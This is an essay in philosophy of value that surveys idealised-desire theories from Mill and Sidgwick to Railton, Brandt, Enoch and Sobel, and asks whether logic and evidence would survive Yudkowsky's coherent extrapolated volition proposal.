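# Would logic and scientific reasoning survive in idealised human values?

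## What is an idealised extrapolation of values, and what would it mean for reason to survive it?

An idealised extrapolation of a person's values is an account of what she would want if she knew more, reasoned better and reflected for longer. Philosophers use such accounts to explain what is good for a person, and sometimes what is right. Her idealised self is the hypothetical version of her who has the extra knowledge and reasoning ability, and the extrapolation procedure is the rule for getting from the actual person to what that self would want. Although the procedure begins by improving her knowledge and reasoning, whether it produces rational values depends largely on what "rational" means when applied to values.

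The simplest case comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred said but has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. Fred would have been happier opening B, he will regret choosing A, he wanted A only because he guessed it held the diamond, and he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. All four descriptions apply to Fred, but in other cases only some may apply. For example, a person who never learns what he missed feels no regret, even if he would have chosen differently had he known.

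People extrapolate each other's wishes in this way all the time. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring her the lemonade because you suppose she would want it if she knew there was no orange juice.

Now suppose that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what code a benevolent AI should have. Fred would need whole disciplines rather than one missing fact, along with new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. Yudkowsky thinks that even a crash course would take years, that versions of Fred whose histories diverged by chance would probably write different AIs, and that today's Fred might not recognise any of those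 versions as himself. Some of Fred's present wishes are still relevant. For example, he may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covers the solar system with them.

In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred has to change as well as learn. He intends to kill Steve. He says that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact he hates Steve and has made up the reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. As he matures, he learns that the celestial beings are a myth, but his wish to be rid of hatred grows stronger. Once his hatred has diminished, his old plan horrifies him, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Fred's ideal survives the loss of the superstition it came with. Most people will be glad of that, but a pointless taboo could outlive its supporting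 myth in the same way.

### From competent judges to coherent extrapolated volition

The idea is much older than AI. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill wanted a way to rank pleasures by quality as well as amount. He relied on competent judges, who are real people qualified by having experienced both of the pleasures being compared. The better pleasure is the one that all or almost all of them decidedly prefer, leaving aside any moral obligation to prefer it. If they disagree, the majority decides.

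In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick considered an account on which a man's good on the whole is what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, the consequences of every course open to him. The account includes the word "now" because Sidgwick thought that some conduct spoils people's desires so thoroughly that they never come to regret it, and he did not want the lifelong satisfaction of a "contented pig" to count as proof that the pig had chosen well.

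He also noticed that this formula contains no "dictate of Reason". It is a factual claim about which desires would prevail under full foresight. Sidgwick preferred a different formula, on which my good is what I would desire if my desires were in harmony with reason. That definition rules out irrational idealised values, but it requires an account of what makes a desire harmonise with reason. If the definition mentions only foresight and imagination, we would still have to find out whether the resulting values are rational.

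Later philosophers developed the foresight formula into full-information theories, in which the idealised self knows every fact relevant to her choice. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces these theories from Mill and Sidgwick through Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi and John Rawls to Peter Railton. He gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. He also imagines having no desire for pineapple only because he has never tasted it. For Sobel, such a theory is subjective if the informed desire makes something good for the person, rather than merely indicating that it is. Idealising subjectivism is the view that something is valuable for a person because her idealised self would value it. Philosophers dispute whether anyone who holds this view has a good reason to idealise at all.

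In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton gives the idealised self complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, along with flawless instrumental rationality, or skill in choosing effective means to his ends. Railton's test is what this idealised self would want his ordinary self to want. What he would want for himself is a poor guide, because his needs differ from those of his ordinary self. For example, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, co-written by the user crazy88, points out that an ordinary person has reason to look up cinema times, while his fully informed counterpart already knows them. Railton's own example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His idealised self, "Lonnie-Plus", would want him to want clear fluids.

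Lonnie already wants to feel better, so the added facts only correct his choice of means. Facts are less useful for working out what someone would want for its own sake. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes David, who is miserable abroad and does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. To know whether David's idealised self would want him to go, an observer would need to know whether David would value music for its own sake, and Zhuang argues that an observer cannot learn this from descriptive facts. Information corrects people's choice of means more readily than it explains their ends, and several of the ways values might be irrational concern ends.

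Yudkowsky put the old idea to a practical use. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want under certain improvements, where those wishes agree. He states it as a string of clauses:

- *Knew more.* Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- *Thought faster.* This also covers thinking better. A person who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks finds, after another week's thought, a simpler way that she prefers.
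- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred's hatred of Steve loses its influence, because Fred wishes he did not hate.
- *Had grown up farther together.* The procedure models people who influence one another, since nobody grows up alone in a padded cell.
- *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges.* Where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI leaves the options open.
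- *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere.* Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, confused one of 60%.
- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* Only those desires count that a person would want the procedure to count.
- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* The extrapolated people may rewrite the procedure itself, a step called renormalisation.

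Only the first two clauses are directly about knowledge and thinking. The third is about character, and people may or may not wish they were more logical. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is more explicit about reasoning. For an individual, it lists three kinds of improvement: more true knowledge, the ability to consider more arguments and assess their validity, and greater self-knowledge with some added self-control.

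Yudkowsky also proposed three rough measures of how well an extrapolation has gone, and called them ad hoc. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when the best forecast is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction within your extrapolated wishes, as when you would not want the banana if you were given it but would complain if you were denied it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation; at medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious; and at long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

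Fred himself would be muddled about the boxes if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in B, refused to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant on finding A empty. Yudkowsky also worries about distance, and imagines far-future selves who would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one alive can grasp. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying it. His rule was that, as distance grows, a command to act should lose force much faster than a veto. Later in the same paper, he came to doubt that the initial procedure should contain such a rule.

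Muddle is the only one of these measures that bears directly on rationality. A prejudice would have little spread, no muddle and short distance if everyone shared it, it survived the added knowledge, and people could easily explain it to their present selves.

### Where reason can enter

Reason could be present or absent in the process that computes the extrapolation, in the idealised self's thinking, and in the resulting values. Soundness in one does not ensure soundness in the others.

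Yudkowsky wants CEV to rest on a question of fact that an AI can answer by ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which means adjusting probabilities to evidence. Arbital compares the proposal to a dispute between two scientists whose figures for the mass of an electron differ by a factor of a million. They could still agree to build an AI that uses probability theory and favours simple hypotheses, and let it work out the answer. The comparison explains why people with different moral views might accept CEV in advance, but it is less helpful for understanding the result. Good method tends to find the mass of an electron, but an extrapolation describes a mind, so if that mind is superstitious, an accurate description will include its superstitions.

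Yudkowsky comes close to this point in a comment under the post that crazy88 co-wrote. A man is about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water, and an accurate model of him predicts that he will drink it. To help him, the AI must separate what he ultimately wants from what he believes, replace his beliefs with its own, and run the model again. This saves him because his mistake was in his beliefs. If the fault lay in what he ultimately wanted, replacing his beliefs could leave it unchanged, so a perfectly logical calculation can still produce illogical values.

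The idealised self reasons her way from better information to a verdict. Arbital's procedure is meant to admit valid arguments and exclude things that merely change people's minds, such as a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the brain. The spiral is easy to classify, but ordinary moral persuasion is harder. *Morality Isn't Logical* contrasts it with mathematics, where a verified proof in a consistent system rules out any proof of the opposite. Moral arguments are constantly overturned, and the outcome of moral reasoning plausibly depends on the order of the arguments or the listener's mood. If so, two equally careful idealised versions of the same woman could reach different values because they had read the same books in a different order.

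Many philosophers describe careful moral thinking as a search for reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the stable state a person reaches by working back and forth between her judgements about particular cases and the principles she thinks govern them, revising either until they fit acceptably together. The method applies to logic as well as to morals. An encyclopedia entry also called *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Nelson Goodman, who wrote in 1955 that justification consists in "making mutual adjustments between rules and accepted inferences". On that view, the rules of inference can also be revised, and a thinker who starts with bad inferences might adjust her rules to suit them.

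### Four ways for values to be irrational

People who call a value irrational may mean that it rests on bad inference, that it is inconsistent with other values, that its aim is arbitrary, or that it gives no weight to truth and reasoning. Idealisation might fix some of these faults but not others, and the later questions cover them in this order.

Bad inference is a failure of epistemic rationality, which means forming beliefs by sound inference from evidence. Suppose two left-handed colleagues once cheated a woman, and she concluded that left-handed people are dishonest and now wants her firm to hire none. Her wish rests on a generalisation that two cases cannot support. Fred lacked only a fact, and learning it corrected him, but more facts might not correct the woman, because she could explain away every honest left-handed person she met.

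Values can be inconsistent in two ways. They can lack logical consistency, which a set of judgements has if all of them can be true together. A man who believes that lying is always wrong and that he was right to lie about his grandmother's cooking has logically inconsistent judgements. Values can also lack choice coherence, which preferences have if they obey the axioms of rational choice, such as transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers x to y and y to z to prefer x to z. Arbital describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He doesn't contradict himself, since all three statements about his preferences are true, but no ranking of the toppings fits them. Experimenters in behavioural economics can produce circular preferences like these in people by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different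 quality.

An arbitrary end is an aim that draws a distinction for no apparent reason, but involves no false belief or inconsistency. Imagine a man who cares what happens to people on his own bank of a river and not at all about those on the other. He believes nothing false about either group, has no ties on one side that he lacks on the other, and applies his rule without exception. We may feel sure that something is wrong with him but find it hard to name the mistake, and more facts about the river would not obviously help.

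Indifference to truth is a different case, because it concerns the place of reason among a person's own values. A man reads his horoscope every morning and arranges his day by it. He knows that astrology has no evidence behind it, but he enjoys the ritual and would not give up the smallest comfort to have truer beliefs. This need not be a poor way to get what he wants. Railton notes that reliable ways of forming beliefs have drawbacks as well as benefits, and that success in some pursuits, perhaps religious ones, may be incompatible with them. The man can reason as well as anyone, but he sees no point in it when it would mean losing something he likes. His case counts against Mill's confidence that "no intelligent human being would consent to be a fool", even one persuaded that the fool was better satisfied.

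## What is idealising a person's values supposed to guarantee?

Theories that idealise a person usually improve her in several ways. Her idealised self knows the relevant facts, pictures them vividly, reasons without error, has consistent attitudes and thinks calmly. These improvements correct different mistakes, and a person could gain some without the others.

### What each improvement corrects

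Full information removes ignorance and false belief. In the standard example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to drink from a glass without knowing that it holds petrol.

Taken literally, full information would also make much good reasoning unnecessary. The woman who distrusts left-handed people has made a bad inference, but someone who knew every fact would know how honest left-handed people are without having to infer it. Such a being, however, is hardly a person. Roderick Firth, who in 1952 analysed moral judgements in terms of the reactions of an ideal observer, admitted that any plausible description of one would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that it is unclear how we could know such an observer's reactions, or why they should bind us. Many theorists require less. Williams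 required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only accurate powers of imagination. On these weaker versions the idealised self still has to make inferences, so correct inference becomes a separate requirement.

Correct inference stops people from believing what their evidence doesn't support and brings out the consequences of what they already accept, but it can't determine what they should want in the first place. We can't conclude whether the man should drink the petrol until we add that he wants to stay alive. Vivid imagination corrects our habit of giving too little weight to things we know only as words or figures, but it doesn't settle how much weight would be right. Requiring consistency exposes conflicts but doesn't determine which side should give way.

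Calm removes the passing effects of fear and anger. A theorist who requires it has to explain why we should trust our calm judgements over our upset ones, since some things, such as an injustice, may be easier to appreciate when we are upset. The idealised self's calm may also make her a bad example to follow. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, retells the philosopher Michael Smith's story of a squash player who loses so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. His calm self would walk over and shake hands. If the enraged player tried that, he might hit his opponent, so he would do better to leave the court. Smith and Jurjako, like Railton, therefore rely on the idealised self's advice rather than her example.

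### Which mistakes are mistakes about means?

Each of these eight people would have a change of heart under some form of idealisation:

1. A man takes his puppy to the park to make it happy. The puppy is a robot that feels nothing, and he would stop worrying about its happiness if he knew.
2. A woman campaigns passionately for a cause. She would drop it if she realised that she had taken it up to impress a friend.
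3. A man wants average happiness to be as high as possible. He would switch to total happiness if someone pointed out that, in a world where everyone lives in agony, his principle favours adding people whose agony is slightly milder.
4. A woman is about to buy a sailing boat, though she knows that the same money would probably save several lives if she gave it to charity. If she pictured those lives vividly, she would give it away.
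5. A patient will die unless surgeons amputate his foot. He refuses out of terror, although on calm reflection he would want himself to agree.
6. The diner with circular preferences among pizza toppings would put them in order if he noticed that he keeps paying to swap one for another.
7. A man thinks that he must ruin an expensive coat to save a child drowning in front of him, that he may buy such a coat instead of saving a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the cases. If he had to give up one of these, he would give up the last.
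8. A woman longs for her colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes that she didn't.

Only the owner of the robot puppy seems to make a plain mistake about means, and whether he does depends on his aim. If he wants a conscious animal to be happy, walks in the park do nothing to bring that about, and learning that the puppy is a robot corrects him without changing his aim. If he simply loves that particular object, learning what it is made of reveals no error.

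Three of the others come closer to mistakes about means than this suggests. The patient wants to live more than he wants to keep his foot, so his refusal defeats his stronger aim. Although he isn't ignorant of anything, he fails by his own standards as clearly as the man with the petrol does. The diner loses money for nothing, which he presumably minds, but his wish to keep his money doesn't determine which of his three preferences he should change. The case of the boat could go either way. If the woman already cares about strangers' lives and has misjudged how much is at stake, a vivid picture corrects her mistake. If she didn't care about them until she pictured them, the picture has given her a new concern, and we would need a further reason to call that a correction.

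In the remaining cases, no fact or rule of inference settles the matter. The campaigner's cause may be good however she came to it, and she drops it only because she dislikes her motive. The man with the coat cannot consistently keep all three of his judgements, but someone else could remove the conflict by deciding that it is permissible to let the nearby child drown. The man who cares about average happiness has learned what his principle implies, but another person could accept the implication and keep the principle. The woman who hates her colleague has a desire and a wish to be rid of it, and we need a reason for letting the wish overrule the desire. Most of us side with the wish, but that may be because we disapprove of cruelty. If she wished to be rid of a kind impulse, we would be less ready to let the wish overrule it.

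So the claim about the puppy's owner is right if a "plain" mistake is one that a missing fact fully explains, but too strong if it means that idealisation can't identify any other failure by the person's own standards. Either way, theorists who want idealisation to handle all eight cases need something besides the correction of means, and they must say what it is.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

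The philosopher Richard Brandt combined several of these improvements into a single test. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person confronts one of her desires with relevant information, by which Brandt meant the available facts and the principles of logic. She repeatedly calls this information to mind "in an ideally vivid way" at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive the process and irrational if it would fade.

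Suppose a dog bit a man when he was three, and he has avoided dogs ever since. Whenever he is about to cross the road to avoid a spaniel, he reminds himself how rarely spaniels bite and pictures this one lying by a fire. He already knew that spaniels rarely bite, but knowing it had never affected his old association between dogs and pain. With enough repetition, that association may weaken, and his aversion with it.

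A desire can pass or fail Brandt's test regardless of what it is for. If the sadistic woman's pleasure in her colleague's failures survived the test, it would be rational in Brandt's sense, and if her generosity to her friends faded, it would be irrational. She dwells on facts and logic during the process, but the result depends on how she happens to react. Two people could rehearse the same sound argument against a prejudice, and only one of them might lose it. The other's prejudice would then pass the test.

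The philosopher Adrian Piper bases an objection on this feature. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she argues that Brandt confuses conditioning, in which one mental event weakens or strengthens another, with deliberation, in which a person follows reasons. She thinks he has given us only a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. She also worries that the same techniques could undo too many desires. Brandt had tried to limit this by counting a desire as irrational only to the extent that repetition "would actually diminish it". Piper replies that "would" still refers to an imagined situation, so "actually" adds nothing. This second objection seems too quick. Sugar that nobody has put in water would still actually dissolve if someone did, and there may be similar facts about which of a person's fears would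 fade. Her first objection is harder to answer, because a desire can fade for reasons that have nothing to do with its merits.

Brandt's account of relevance makes this worse, because he counts information as relevant if having it in mind would affect the desire. A fact that merely puts someone off is then as relevant as one that shows the desire to be mistaken.

One well-known objection concerns vividness. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, points out that the same facts can be represented vividly in many ways, and that these can affect our desires differently. Someone deciding whether to become a surgeon could read a table of survival rates, watch an operation or listen to a grateful patient. All three might be accurate, and each might leave her with a different desire. Unless one way of presenting the facts is the right one, there may be no single answer to what she would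 want after cognitive psychotherapy.

Allan Gibbard objects in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that vivid awareness can distort preferences as well as correct them. A dinner guest who dwells, accurately and in detail, on what is happening in everyone's stomachs might lose his wish to eat in company, and repeating the exercise might never restore it. Yet he would have learned nothing that counts against dinner parties. By Brandt's test his wish would count as irrational, but it seems more natural to say that dwelling on the facts has spoiled a good desire.

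A recent critic of Jurjako makes a similar point about deliberation. In this version of Williams's story, the drinker thinks carefully about his situation, begins to wonder how many waiters are dishonest, and becomes so frightened that he never wants to drink in a bar again. Jurjako answers that a person's reasons need not depend on the desires he would have after actually deliberating in this way. An adviser can take account of the drinker as he is, including his fear, and warn him about the petrol while still wanting him to have gin. This deals with the frightened drinker but gives up Brandt's simple test, since the adviser now has to judge which effects of information to pass on and which to disregard.

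Adding calm to the procedure would not avoid that judgement. Enough calm might let a dinner guest think about digestion without disgust, but it might also let a boat-buyer picture dying strangers without being moved. To decide how vivid and how calm the reflection should be, we need some idea of which responses are appropriate, which is what we were supposed to learn from the procedure.

### Enoch's watch

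*Why Idealize?* (Enoch, 2005) asks the more basic question of what reason a subjectivist has to idealise at all. Enoch's argument, which Sobel sets out in order to answer it, begins with the example of a watch.

Checking your watch's battery and mechanism makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to match it. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it read would be correct, so accuracy would give you no reason to change the battery. Improving a person's knowledge and reasoning would likewise be an obvious precaution if she were detecting values that already existed. Idealising subjectivists deny that she is, because they hold that her responses make things valuable. They therefore lack this reason for idealising her.

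Enoch then considers other reasons for idealising. One is that theories based on informed desires give more plausible answers than theories based on actual desires. He grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many theories could be made to fit the answers we want, so a good theory needs something else in its favour. Another reason is that people already treat informed responses as more authoritative. For example, we discount the opinion of someone who praises lifelong solitude without knowing what it would be like. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this habit is that we believe, perhaps wrongly, in independent facts about value, and treat informed people as better at detecting them. He allows that subjectivists can respond that our ordinary thinking about value is confused, and offer their theory as a replacement that keeps the useful parts.

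He also claims that subjectivists have a natural reason to stay with actual desires. They want a person's good to be connected with what moves her, and her actual desires are what move her. They therefore face a dilemma, because theories based on actual desires give hopeless answers, while theories based on idealised desires seem to have lost their rationale.

The argument challenges reasoning about what to want for its own sake. If no facts about value exist until the idealised self has responded, it is hard to see why careful, logical reasoning should give those responses more authority than muddled reasoning would. Ordinary factual reasoning is unaffected. Fred's beliefs don't change which box holds the diamond, so there is a fact he can discover by good inference.

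### What Sobel's reply covers

Sobel answers that idealisation is meant to get a different fact right, namely what each option would really be like. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organisers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first spoonful. They can do this without knowing which flavour she will choose or supposing that one is the correct favourite. The precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and her liking then determines which is her favourite.

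In the same way, Sobel says, someone whose desire depends on a false picture of an option in one sense wants the option she imagines, not the real one. A subjectivist who thinks people benefit from getting what they want therefore has a reason to look to desires that respond to what their objects are really like. Sobel also denies that relying on such desires cuts a person off from her own good. Visitors ask locals which restaurants they would like, and they don't feel that the resulting preference belongs to a stranger. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the problem remained.

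Sobel's reply seems to succeed on facts and imagination. It gives a person's idealised self something to be right about that doesn't depend on her desires, without assuming any independent values. The ideal may be unattainable, as he admits. In an earlier paper he argued that nobody could get an accurate impression of every possible first kiss, because after a few of them the next would no longer feel like a first.

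The reply covers logic only in part. A person often has to reason to know what an option would be like. The woman who refuses to hire left-handed people has a false picture of working with them, and better inference would correct it. But under this reply, she needs only as much reasoning as an accurate picture requires. Sobel himself suggests that Williams and Lewis didn't require full information because a person can know what it would be like to live with an option without knowing every truth. By the same reasoning, she doesn't need to be logical about everything. She could have an excellent grasp of every life open to her and still reason badly about matters that make no difference to how those lives would go.

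The reply gives even less reason to expect consistency. The taster could have an accurate impression of all three flavours and still prefer vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to strawberry, and strawberry to vanilla. Stricter precautions by the organisers would not remove this circle, because it would not come from misperceiving the flavours.

Sobel mentions a second possible reply but sets it aside because he doubts that subjectivists have had it in mind. It starts from Hume's view that the role of reason is to discover what is true and false. Desires are neither true nor false, but a person who forms her desires using complete and accurate information has let reason influence them as far as it can. This gives good inference a more general role than the ice-cream test does, but it still doesn't cover consistency among desires, because two desires can conflict without involving any falsehood.

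### Replies from the 2020s

Ben-Moshe defends idealisation by describing how people come to do it. His model is Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined judge who knows the facts and has no personal stake in the case. A child enjoys his mother's praise for a drawing until he realises that she has mistaken his brother's drawing for his. Later, even when she praises his own work, he may want the opinion of somebody who isn't his mother. In this way, people who want to deserve approval look past badly informed and partial judges and imagine a better one. Ben-Moshe argues that our patterns of approval are our first assessments of conduct, so it is reasonable to think that approval corrected in these ways constitutes what is morally appropriate.

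This makes the appeal to information and impartiality look much less arbitrary, because people already complain that their critics are uninformed or biased. The last step is weaker. A child who wants to deserve praise seems to think that the drawing is good or bad whatever anyone thinks of it, and Enoch could say that the better judge is just better at noticing which it is. Ben-Moshe accepts that he has not ruled this out.

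Jurjako takes the way out that Enoch left open. He argues that even if people ordinarily think of reasons for action as independent of anyone's responses, science may give us grounds to revise that belief, as some philosophers think it has with colour. On such a view, to be green is to look green to ordinary perceivers in normal light. The colour example is a good answer to the watch example, because we have a reason to carry a piece of cloth to the window even if its colour depends on how it looks to us. Jurjako adds that any theory on which people can be wrong about their reasons has to separate how things seem from how they are, and idealisation is a way to do that.

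The analogy supports only a modest kind of idealisation, however. Normal light and ordinary eyesight are common, and we can check what people see under those conditions. A person with full information and faultless logic is nothing like an ordinary perceiver. In *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, Sun (2026) raises a different worry, that revising the idea of a moral reason might remove the point of moral talk. If people need that idea to say that some things matter whatever anyone feels, a revised idea that drops this may not be worth keeping. Jurjako expects moral practice to survive because it helps people to live together.

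Jurjako also has a reply that requires no revision. Some surveys suggest that ordinary people do not consistently treat morality as objective. If so, Enoch was wrong about the assumptions behind our habits of justification. These surveys often ask whether two people who disagree about a moral question could both be right. Sun points out that those who answer yes may be thinking of two different situations, in which case their answer is not evidence about objectivity. Jurjako replies that he needs only a neutral result, because it was Enoch who claimed that ordinary thinking treats morality as objective.

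For Jurjako, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if she would be disposed to do it because of that fact in conditions where she is rational. Like Sidgwick's second formula, this excludes irrational responses by definition, so how far it protects logic depends on what "rational" means. Jurjako deliberately builds little into the term, roughly skill in choosing means and a tendency to avoid self-defeating patterns of thought, action and desire. He leaves the rest for people to refine and negotiate, and he does not expect all rational people to agree.

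Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks that critics and defenders of idealisation have both gone wrong by overlooking how different its roles can be. The replies to Enoch support his view. An argument for giving someone more facts may provide no reason to make her impartial, and an argument for either change is not an argument for making her consistent.

### Does consistency deserve priority?

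Many theories of idealised values treat consistency as a hard constraint, so any set of values containing a conflict has to change until the conflict is gone. Consistency could instead be one of several things a person cares about, and she might sometimes sacrifice it for the others. If consistency would require giving up something she loves, she may wonder why her preference for it should automatically win.

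Whether idealisation should remove a conflict depends on what is in conflict. Suppose that a woman wants to be at her sister's wedding and also at the bedside of a dying friend on the same afternoon. She cannot satisfy both desires, but she has not contradicted herself, because they conflict only in their timing. She will have to choose where to go, but her idealised self need not stop wanting the other thing, and we might think less of her if she did. A procedure that removed every conflict of this kind would make her desires more consistent by taking away something she was right to care about, or at least had no reason to give up.

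Judgements are different. If a man believes both that it is all right to buy the coat and that it isn't, at least one of his beliefs is false. An idealised self who held both beliefs would give him no usable answer. That is a reason to require the idealised self's verdicts to be consistent, however the person feels about consistency. A subjectivist can accept this argument without believing in independent facts about value, because it rests on what we need from an answer. The argument doesn't require the idealised self to have an answer to every question, since she could be undecided about the coat without contradicting herself.

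Plans fall somewhere in between. A person who spends the morning undoing what she did the night before will get less of whatever she wants, even though she has not said anything false. Consistency in plans therefore matters to almost anyone who has aims, and it usually matters more as the plans get longer and more expensive. But it can be outweighed. Someone who now and then changes his mind about dinner loses little, and ranking every possible meal might take him more effort than the occasional wasted trip to the shop.

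Even where consistency has priority, it doesn't determine which position to take. The man with the coat could consistently decide that distance makes a moral difference and keep his money, decide that it makes no difference and give the money away, or let both children die.

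## Are logic and evidence fixed in advance, or could the extrapolation drop them?

Under CEV, logic and evidence are fixed at the start but could be dropped later. Its designers decide that the idealised people know more and think better, so the first extrapolation takes account of evidence whether or not anyone asked for that. Those people may then replace the extrapolation procedure with a different one, and the proposal doesn't require the new one to use evidence. In Brandt's and Railton's theories, by contrast, the philosopher decides how to improve a person, and the person's idealised self has no say in it.

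### What the designers fix and what they leave open

Yudkowsky thinks that some starting point has to be fixed in advance, because "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". To find out what humanity wants, an AI needs an initial procedure that is defined well enough for engineers to build and good enough to answer very complicated questions. "Knew more" and "thought faster" are part of that initial procedure. Once it is running, the AI can work out which procedure the extrapolated people would prefer, or more generally what code they would want it to run. That code might not be another way of extrapolating wishes, or any kind of benevolent AI.

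Two clauses let people change how their values are extrapolated. Under "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", Fred might remove his hatred of Steve before the procedure works out what sort of AI he would want. As the clause is written, he might also remove his curiosity, or his habit of doubting what his elders tell him. Renormalisation goes further because it also lets people change the clauses about knowledge and thinking.

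Suppose that the extrapolated people, well informed and clear-headed, agree overwhelmingly that the next procedure should follow an ancient scripture wherever scripture and evidence conflict. The first procedure has no rule against this, so the AI would write the new procedure. Yudkowsky jokingly tells admirers of the Pnakotic Manuscripts, an ancient text from horror fiction, that "you're covered" if the manuscripts are truly the source of all goodness. He means that if some morality is so evident that any open-minded person would accept it, the extrapolated people will accept it too and can write it in. But they will write in whatever they decide to accept, and the clause does not require them to accept it because it is true.

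Yudkowsky came to think that a strong enough majority should be able to rewrite the procedure outright, because people who have to compromise on how to get rid of compromise will probably never get rid of it. He also wanted the first procedure to avoid rules that are easier to add than to remove. A permanent rule that evidence always takes priority would be one, but a rule that dropped evidence could be one too. If the second procedure ignored evidence, the people it modelled might never find out what had gone wrong, and so might never have a reason to bring evidence back.

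Yudkowsky considered adding a safeguard outside the sequence of procedures: a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and answer yes or no. She would judge by present-day standards, so she could refuse a future governed by the Pnakotic Manuscripts. Yudkowsky was not sure the theory would need her. He also expected even a good future to horrify us in some ways, just as Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of America in 2000. The judge therefore couldn't safely veto everything that looked irrational to her.

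Some logic would probably survive even if the vote favoured the scripture. To follow the scripture, an AI would have to work out what the passages imply for situations their authors never imagined, and predict the effects of its own actions. It would still use inference and evidence to do this, but would no longer accept any evidence that the scripture was wrong.

### Choosing a wiser standard

A reader named Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky whether the best goal for an AI might be the vision of a few rare people, which most others would come to share once they were wise enough. He replied that a procedure for finding wisdom needs some account of what wisdom is, and that this account can only come from people's own judgements. The procedure can't define "wiser" as what Fred would mean by it if he were wiser, because applying that definition already requires knowing what "wiser" means. In the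 same way, he says, you cannot ask which definition of the nonsense word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier.

But you can ask what you would mean by wisdom if you knew more and thought faster. Then you can ask what that slightly wiser self would mean by it, and so on, keeping track of how far you have come. He compares this to climbing a mountain from its foothills, with no hook hanging from the sky to lift you to the top.

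We can write this as a sequence. Let S₀ be the standard that a person now uses to judge ways of forming beliefs, and let F be the facts that the procedure gives her. Then:

Sₙ₊₁ = the standard she would pick if she knew F and judged by Sₙ.

Each step uses only the standard before it, so the definition isn't circular. The sequence settles if she reaches a standard she would pick again, so that Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ. It might also loop, if one standard led her to a second and the second led her back, or it might never settle. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures could lead to different end points, each best by its own criterion. He doesn't mind this as long as people end up somewhere good to live.

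In a hypothetical fishing village, three people want to know each evening whether there will be a storm the next day. The village has an old almanac with a forecast for every date and the words "Trust this almanac above every other source" on its first page. Over the last 100 days, the almanac was right 50 times, the colour of the evening sky 60 times and the harbour barometer 80 times. None of the three people has seen these figures.

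Greta trusts whichever method has predicted the weather best. She has been going by the sky, but switches to the barometer when she sees figures showing that it has predicted better. This changes her method but not her standard. When she considers whether to go on choosing methods by their records, she looks at how that has turned out. She finds that methods with good records have mostly kept working, so she keeps her standard.

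Walter trusts the almanac because of the words on its first page. He now learns that it has been no more accurate than a coin toss. But his standard ranks the almanac above every other source, including a table of its mistakes, so he keeps his standard too.

Joan also trusts the almanac, but for a different reason. She believes that it foretold a great flood a century before it came, and that only a miracle could explain this. One of the facts she receives is that the printer added the page about the flood a year after the flood. Joan trusted the almanac because she thinks people should trust a source that tells them things they couldn't otherwise have known. By that standard she no longer has a reason to trust it, and she becomes interested in the barometer.

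Before the facts were known, Walter and Joan consulted the same book and gave the same forecasts. We could have told them apart only by asking why they trusted the book, and an extrapolation procedure would also need to examine their reasons for trusting it.

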